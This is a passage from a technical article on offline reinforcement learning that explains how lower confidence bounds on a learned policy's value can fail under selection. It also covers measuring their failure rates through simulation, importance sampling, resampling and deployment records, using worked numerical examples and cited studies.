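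The two earlier policies show how large the downside can be. Suppose A's true value is 0.60 and B's is 0.55. The table uses a normal approximation to show how often each method picks A.

| Trials of each policy | Highest estimate | Minus two standard errors | Fixed radius, r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 22% | 22% |
| 400 | 98% | 60% | 6% |
| 1,600 | almost 100% | 99% | 0.1% |

The variance penalty eventually selects the better policy because the standard errors shrink. The fixed radius keeps subtracting about 0.1 from A and 0.01 from B, so it selects the worse policy more and more reliably. A radius of 2/T would behave much like the penalty.

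Caution helps if the uncertain policy is the worse one. If A's true value were 0.50, choosing the highest estimate from 100 trials would wrongly pick A 16% of the time, while subtracting two standard errors first would reduce that to 0.3%. An analyst who doesn't know whether the uncertain policy is better or worse can't tell from the failure rate alone whether the extra caution is worthwhile.

Li and colleagues count how often each method wins but don't measure how far the losing methods fall short. A method that usually comes a close second could be better on average than one that wins often but sometimes chooses a terrible policy. The crossover at 400 steps may therefore come too early for an operator who mainly wants to avoid terrible policies.

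### Choosing the level of caution

Recent comparisons in related problems also find that more caution is not always better. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) compares several ways of controlling a system with random disturbances. With a radius of zero, all the robust methods reduce to the ordinary data-driven one. With a very large radius, several become too conservative and perform worse in new conditions. The best radius depends on the true distribution, so an analyst can't compute it. Part of the comparison uses the best radius between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁴ for each method and true distribution, so those results reflect perfect tuning that a user should not expect to achieve.

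Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, study decisions made before an outcome is known, such as how much stock to order. For each size of the uncertainty set, they use data to estimate how often the outcome falls outside the set and how much worse the decision is than one made in hindsight. These estimates form a trade-off curve, from which they remove any size that is worse than another on both measures.

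To avoid underestimating these risks on average, they add an imaginary case with the worst possible loss. If n cases have an average loss of ℓ and no loss can exceed B, the estimate is

(n·ℓ + B) / (n + 1).

If 3 of 30 outcomes fall outside the set, adding one to both counts raises the estimated rate from 10% to 4/31, or 13%. This keeps the estimate from being too low on average over many datasets, but any single estimate may still be too low.

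Zhou and Zhu test the method on four problems, including stock ordering and investment. Three common rules that fix the miss rate at 5% gave good protection but high costs. For some settings in the stock and investment problems, a different amount of caution would have improved both protection and cost.

Choosing a setting from the curve invalidates the estimates for that setting, for the same reason that picking the policy with the highest estimate invalidates that policy's estimate. Zhou and Zhu therefore draw the curve from one half of the data and re-estimate the risks of the chosen setting from the other half.

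Their method needs cases in which the analyst eventually sees the outcome and can work out what the best decision would have been. In offline reinforcement learning, the analyst never observes the new policy's true value, and so can't tell from the record alone whether a bound failed. The analyst has to estimate the curve in a simulator, so the choice of setting depends on how closely the simulator's noise and coverage match the real record's.

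Another option is to make the uncertainty set smaller without giving up the guarantee. In *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline RL*, Lobo, Cousins and colleagues argue that sets designed to contain the true transition probabilities are often unnecessarily large. For each state and action, their method takes a low percentile of the value that follows, calculated over a probability distribution of possible models. This protects against errors in the direction that matters for the policy. In large samples, the radius of the usual sets grows with the number of possible next states, while the radius of theirs does not. With 100 possible next states and a 95% level, the usual radius is about 11.2 standard errors and theirs is 1.64.

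## How can the failure rate of a lower bound be measured?

In a simulator, an analyst can find the true value of any policy and count how often the bound exceeds it. Proofs often don't establish the actual failure rate. For example, Chernozhukov and colleagues show that the policy with the highest bound falls short of that bound with probability at most α + 2r + δ, where α is the nominal level, r is the error of the normal approximation and δ is the chance that the simulated margin is badly off. Both r and δ approach zero as the sample grows, but the theorem doesn't give their values at a particular sample size.

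### Counting failures in a simulator

The analyst chooses an environment, a behaviour policy and an amount of data T, then proceeds as follows.

1. Generate a dataset of size T under the behaviour policy.
2. Do everything with it that one would do with a real dataset: pick the candidate policies, tune the settings, learn a policy and compute its lower bound L.
3. Find the learned policy's true value V in the simulator.
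4. Record a failure if V is below L, and note the size of the gap.
5. Start again with a new, independent dataset. After n runs, divide the number of failures by n.

Step 2 has to include every choice that depends on the data. The theorem of Chernozhukov and colleagues covers a list of policies fixed in advance, and they note that a list learned from the same observations needs a separate argument. A simulation that skips building the list would miss any failures caused by that step. The analyst should also keep every run, as *First-Crossing Reduction and Inference for No-Rescue Effects under Deterministic Rescue* (2026), a statistics paper on treatment effects, does with its simulated datasets. If the analyst drops the datasets on which the learning program crashes, the result describes only those on which it finishes.

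For a small system, the analyst can calculate V exactly in step 3 by solving for the long-run share of time in each state. For a larger one, the analyst has to estimate V with a long simulation, and the simulation's error raises the measured failure rate. Suppose a 5% bound is a normally distributed estimate minus 1.64 standard errors. If the simulated V has half the standard error of that estimate, the bound appears to fail 7.1% of the time. If it has a tenth, the bound appears to fail 5.1% of the time.

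Error in the estimate of true performance may have affected a test in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). The test used one simulator setting as the real world and another, with different lighting, as the simulation. An average over 400 held-out environments served as the robot policy's "true" performance. The intervals sometimes contained that value less often as the number of simulated trials grew. Extra trials narrow the intervals but don't reduce the error in the 400-environment average, so that error could explain part of the decline.

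Step 4 counts a failure only when the lower bound is above the true value, whereas most coverage studies count misses on either side. The two rates can differ greatly. Wei (2025), in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness*, tests a doubly robust interval with both of its component models deliberately wrong, and the interval misses the true value in every run. But the estimate is about 0.61 too low on average, so a lower bound built from it would almost always have held. If the estimate had been too high by the same amount, the bound would almost always have failed.

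The measured failure rate also depends on the environment. Selection raises it most when several policies are about equally good, so a demanding test includes ties, near ties and poorly covered actions. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) draws a new random environment for each run in some of its experiments, which gives an average over environments, but an average can hide an environment where the bound fails often. For example, a bound that fails 0.5% of the time in nine environments and 45% of the time in a tenth has an average failure rate of about 5%.

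### Two ways to get a flattering answer

One way to measure the failure rate is to learn a policy once and then test its bound on new datasets. Errors in the new datasets did not affect which policy was chosen, so this test measures the failure rate for a fixed policy. With ten equally good policies, independent errors and 95% bounds, the test would give a failure rate of 5%, although the highest of the ten bounds fails 40% of the time.

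Tuning a bound on the same runs that measure its failure rate makes the reported rate too low. Suppose an analyst subtracts an offset from each estimate to get the bound, uses 20 runs to find the smallest offset that fails at most once, and reports a failure rate of 5%. That offset equals the second-largest overestimate in the 20 runs. The overestimate in a new run is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the offset with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. An analyst who tunes until there are no failures reports 0%, but the true rate averages 1/21, or 4.8%.

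With 1,000 runs and 50 permitted failures, the true failure rate averages 51/1,001, so the distortion almost disappears. With fewer runs, the analyst can tune on one batch of runs and count failures on another. Li and colleagues had no second batch in their GridWorld experiment, so a user who picked a setting from their trade-off curves could not rely on the failure rate plotted for it.

### How many runs?

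If the true failure rate is p, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The last column of the table gives the exact 95% interval for the failure rate when 5% of the runs fail.

| Runs | Highest rate compatible with no failures | Interval when 5% of runs fail |
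|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 0.1% to 25% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.6% to 11% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 3.3% to 7.3% |
| 1,800 | 0.17% | 4.0% to 6.1% |

Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, or 473 if the analyst decides in advance to allow one. Estimating a rate near 5% to within one percentage point takes about

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,800 runs.

Small experiments reveal little about low failure rates. Suppose Li and colleagues had counted bound failures in their 100 machine-replacement runs. The probability of seeing no failures would have been 33% if the true rate was the intended 1.1%, and 88% if it was the 0.13% from the normal approximation, so even zero failures would not have distinguished the two rates.

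Comparing two bounds takes fewer runs if both use the same datasets. Suppose one bound fails in 50 of 1,000 datasets and another in 60. With separate datasets for each bound, a difference of 10 is about one standard error. With shared datasets, the second bound might fail in the same 50 and in 10 others. If the two bounds were equally reliable, the same bound would fail in all ten disagreements in only about one experiment in 500.

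Testing a bound on more cases does not replace computing it from more datasets. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees* (Ek, Zachariah and colleagues, 2023) studies a limit that the loss in a single new case should rarely exceed, using 1,000 runs of 1,000 new cases each. The cases in each run share one limit, computed from one dataset, so the million cases are not a million independent tests. For a bound on a policy's expected return, more cases per run only make V more accurate.

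### Studies that repeat the learning step

Most coverage studies test a policy fixed in advance, but Wei learns a new policy from each simulated dataset. Each setting has 500 datasets, with 100 to 1,000 episodes of 25 or 50 steps. One task has six states, each with a clearly best action. Another has a single state with equally good actions, and further tasks have near ties or poor coverage.

After an initial training sample, Wei's method goes through the episodes in order and scores each one using a policy learned only from earlier episodes, so an episode's random errors can't influence the policy it helps to evaluate. The weighted average of the scores estimates the average value of these successive policies. Since none of these policies can be better than the best policy, a lower bound on their average value is also a lower bound on the best policy's value.

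The table shows the share of nominal 95% intervals and bounds that missed. The first three rows are for episodes of 50 steps.

| Task | Episodes | Type | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One best policy | 100 | Two-sided | 8.4% |
| One best policy | 250 to 1,000 | Two-sided | 4.6% to 5.8% |
| Exact tie (three methods) | 100 to 1,000 | Two-sided | 3.8% to 7.2% |
| All tasks with learned policies | 100 to 1,000 | Lower bound | 3.6% to 8.2% |

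If a bound's true failure rate is 5%, the rate measured over 500 runs will usually fall between 3.1% and 6.9%. Most of the results are therefore compatible with the nominal level. But a rate of 8.2% would rarely occur by chance, even as the highest of a few dozen results, so the bound probably fails somewhat too often in at least one setting.

Wei's target is the value of the best policy, but a disappointment occurs when the learned policy's own value is below the bound. The learned policy is never better than the best one, so these figures can understate the disappointment probability. The difference is small in the task with one best policy. With 100 episodes, the successive policies' values are on average only 0.003 below the best policy's, while the typical estimation error is 0.127. In the task where the actions are exactly tied, the learner keeps choosing between them almost at random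 even with 1,000 episodes, but all the policies have the same value, so the learned policy is as good as the best one.

Much larger experiments are possible in small environments. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) gives a procedure that repeats the cycle of generating data, training and evaluating 100,000 times, with datasets of 10 to 2,000 trajectories. It measures how the trained policies perform relative to the policy that collected the data, rather than how often a reported bound fails. With that many runs, one could measure a failure rate of 5% to within about 0.14 percentage points. Its 2017 predecessor also reports the average performance in the worst few per cent of runs. The gaps recorded in step 4 could similarly show how severe a bound's worst failures are.

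### Estimating a decay rate

To estimate how fast failures become rarer, the analyst keeps the offset or radius fixed, measures the failure rate at several values of T, and plots its logarithm against T. If the failure rate were exactly proportional to exp(−rT), the points would lie on a straight line with slope −r. But the factor in front of the exponential also changes with T and bends the line. A better model is

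log(failure rate) = a − b log T − rT,

where b is 1/2 for a fixed policy with normal errors.

In the earlier example, where the offset is 0.1 and σ = 1, the true decay rate is 0.005. The table uses the exact failure probabilities, so all the error comes from the formula.

| Sample sizes | Failure rates | Estimate of r from a straight line | Estimate of r with b = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 400 | 16% and 2.3% | 0.0065 | 0.0042 |
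| 400 and 800 | 2.3% and 0.23% | 0.0057 | 0.0048 |
| 800 and 1,600 | 0.23% and 0.003% | 0.0054 | 0.0049 |

The straight line makes the bound look safer than it is, and the correction works well only once failures are fairly rare. But rare failures take many runs to measure. With k failures, the logarithm of the measured rate has a standard error of about 1/√k. Getting 25 failures takes about 1,100 runs at T = 400 and 10,700 at T = 800, and the resulting estimate of r still has a standard error of 0.0007, or 14%. At T = 1,600, getting 25 failures would take about 790,000 runs.

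An analyst who makes only 1,000 runs at T = 1,600 will see no failures 97% of the time, and a rate of zero can't be plotted on a logarithmic scale. Leaving the point out biases the fit, because that sample size is then included only in the 3% of experiments where a failure occurs. In those experiments the measured rate is at least 0.1%, more than thirty times too high, so the failure rate seems to decay more slowly than it does. Counting zero as half a failure still gives a rate sixteen times too high.

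Fitting the counts directly is better. For any values of a, b and r, the model gives a failure probability p at each T, and the probability of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The analyst chooses the values of a, b and r that make all the observed counts most probable. Counts of zero then help rule out slow decay, although they can't distinguish fast decay from very fast decay.

### Making rare failures common

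A simulator can also produce rare failures on purpose. The analyst generates datasets from an altered model in which failures are common, and gives each dataset the weight

(its probability under the true model) / (its probability under the altered model).

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failing datasets' weights divided by the total number of datasets. This is importance sampling applied to the environment instead of the policy. V must still be the policy's value in the original environment.

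The water plant's rule subtracts 0.05 from the plug-in estimate. With 400 recorded clean days and a true clogging rate of 0.2, the bound fails in about 0.016% of logs, so measuring the failure rate with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about 640,000 ordinary runs. The analyst can use Sanov's theorem to choose a good altered model. The failing logs closest to the truth have a clogging frequency of about 0.132, so the analyst generates logs at that rate, and roughly half of them fail. A log with 52 cloggings gets a weight of 0.0011, and logs with fewer cloggings get smaller weights. About 380 of these runs give the same precision as 640,000 ordinary runs.

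Learned policies can make this harder because they may fail in many ways. Suppose the learner picks whichever of ten equally good advertisements looks best, and the altered model raises the click rate of only the first. Nearly all the failures will involve that advertisement. The estimate will typically be about a tenth of the true failure rate, and the calculated error will be small because the other kinds of failure hardly ever appear. The remedy is to pick an advertisement at random in each run, raise its click rate, and divide by the average of the dataset's probabilities under all ten altered models.

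### Checks with a single real dataset

A single real dataset can't show how often lower bounds fail, because it yields only one policy and one bound, and V is unknown. For example, Wei used data on 349 participants in a trial of Drink Less, an app for reducing drinking, to learn notification policies. The trial's random notifications had an estimated value of 0.259, based on how often people opened the app in the evening. The 95% lower bound on the improvement over this value was 0.035 with Wei's main method and 0.018 and 0.076 with two others. All three bounds are positive, which suggests that the learned policies would do better than random notifications.

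One way to get repeated datasets is to draw many subsets of the record, rerun the learning and bounding on each, and treat the whole record's estimate as the truth. This underestimates the failure rate because each subset is part of the record it is compared with. For a fixed policy with normal errors, a bound that truly fails 5% of the time appears to fail only 1% of the time when each subset contains half the record, and 4.1% when it contains a tenth. Smaller subsets reduce this bias, but they measure the failure rate for small datasets, such as the 35 people in a tenth of the Drink Less data.

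Drawing episodes with replacement solves the overlap problem and allows datasets of the original size. But outcomes missing from the record are also missing from the "truth". For example, when the plant scores its trials as losses and the log has no heavily weighted episodes, every resample gives a bound of 0 and a "true" value of 0. The measured failure rate is then zero, although the bound has already failed. If the record is one unbroken sequence of days, the analyst must also draw blocks of consecutive days to preserve the dependence between days.

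Another option is to learn the policy and compute its bound on one half of the record, then estimate the policy's value from the other half. This second estimate is unbiased but noisy, so if both halves are equally informative, a correct 5% bound will exceed it about 12% of the time. The results should therefore be compared with 12% rather than 5%. The noise may be much worse for learned policies. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, point out that when a policy is very different from the one that collected the data, much of the test set gets little weight. They propose choosing policies partly for their chance of passing the later test, which favours policies closer to the original.

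A semi-synthetic simulator lets the analyst measure failures at the full sample size. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) uses this approach for curves that show how a language model's performance improves as researchers try more training settings. The study ran 1,024 rounds of random search on real models, used the results to build a simulation with a known true curve, and tested the confidence bands on 1,024 simulated repetitions. For a lower bound on a policy's return, the analyst would fit a simulator to the record, use it to generate new records of the same length, and repeat the learning step on each.

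Such a test can reveal the effects of selection, small samples and poor coverage, but only under the simulator's assumptions. A simulator that treats days as independent can't show how algal blooms would affect the plant's bound. The analyst can deliberately build in some violations of the bound's assumptions. Ek and colleagues allow the true odds of each past action to differ from the estimated odds by a factor of up to Γ, perhaps because doctors reacted to unrecorded symptoms. A simulator could include a hidden symptom that affects both the treatment and the outcome. More data would not remove the resulting error, so a bound that doesn't account for it may fail more often as the record grows.

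Sometimes a second group of people has already experienced something like the new policy, so their outcomes can serve as its true value. Mandyam and colleagues used data from hospital patients who had received lower doses of potassium to evaluate the higher doses given to other patients, then compared the result with what happened to the higher-dose group. This tests the method on real outcomes, but it is only one comparison. Because doctors chose the doses, the two groups may also have differed in ways that the data do not show.

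### Records of past deployments

An organisation that has deployed many learned policies can compare each reported bound with the policy's later performance. This check includes the real learning process and real environments, but it needs many deployments. If 20 policies all met their bounds, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Bounds computed from the same record also tend to fail together. If the 20 policies came from four records, and the bounds from each record either all held or all failed, there would be only four independent tests, and the failure rate could be as high as 53%. The comparison also leaves out policies that the organisation rejected, so it measures the failure rate only among approved policies.

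The organisation also has to measure V after deployment, and a short trial may not settle whether V is above L. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) makes better use of real trials by combining them with simulators. The experimenter can check the resulting intervals after every round, and their coverage guarantee holds however inaccurate the simulators are. If the whole interval lies below L, the organisation can count a failure, and if it lies above L, a success. Otherwise it needs more trials.

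Even an exact measurement of V can mislead if the environment has changed since the data were collected. Suppose the plant reports a lower bound of 0.81 for immediate replacement, and the policy's true value is 0.833 when filters clog at a rate of 0.2. If the water then gets dirtier and the rate rises to 0.25, the policy earns only 0.80. The deployment looks like a failure, although the bound was correct for the conditions under which the data were collected. Cleaner water could instead hide a real statistical failure, by raising the policy's value above a bound that was too high for the original conditions.

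Running the old policy on another filter at the same time would show that something had changed, because its average would fall from 0.813 to 0.800. But subtracting that 0.013 would not correct the comparison, because dirtier water affects the two policies differently and lowered the new policy's average by 0.033.

The plant could separate the two explanations if it had kept a second, independent log from the original period. Comparing the clogging rate in that log with the rate after deployment would show how much the environment had changed. The plant could also use the log to get a fresh estimate of what the new policy would have earned under the original conditions, which is the value the bound was supposed to stay below.
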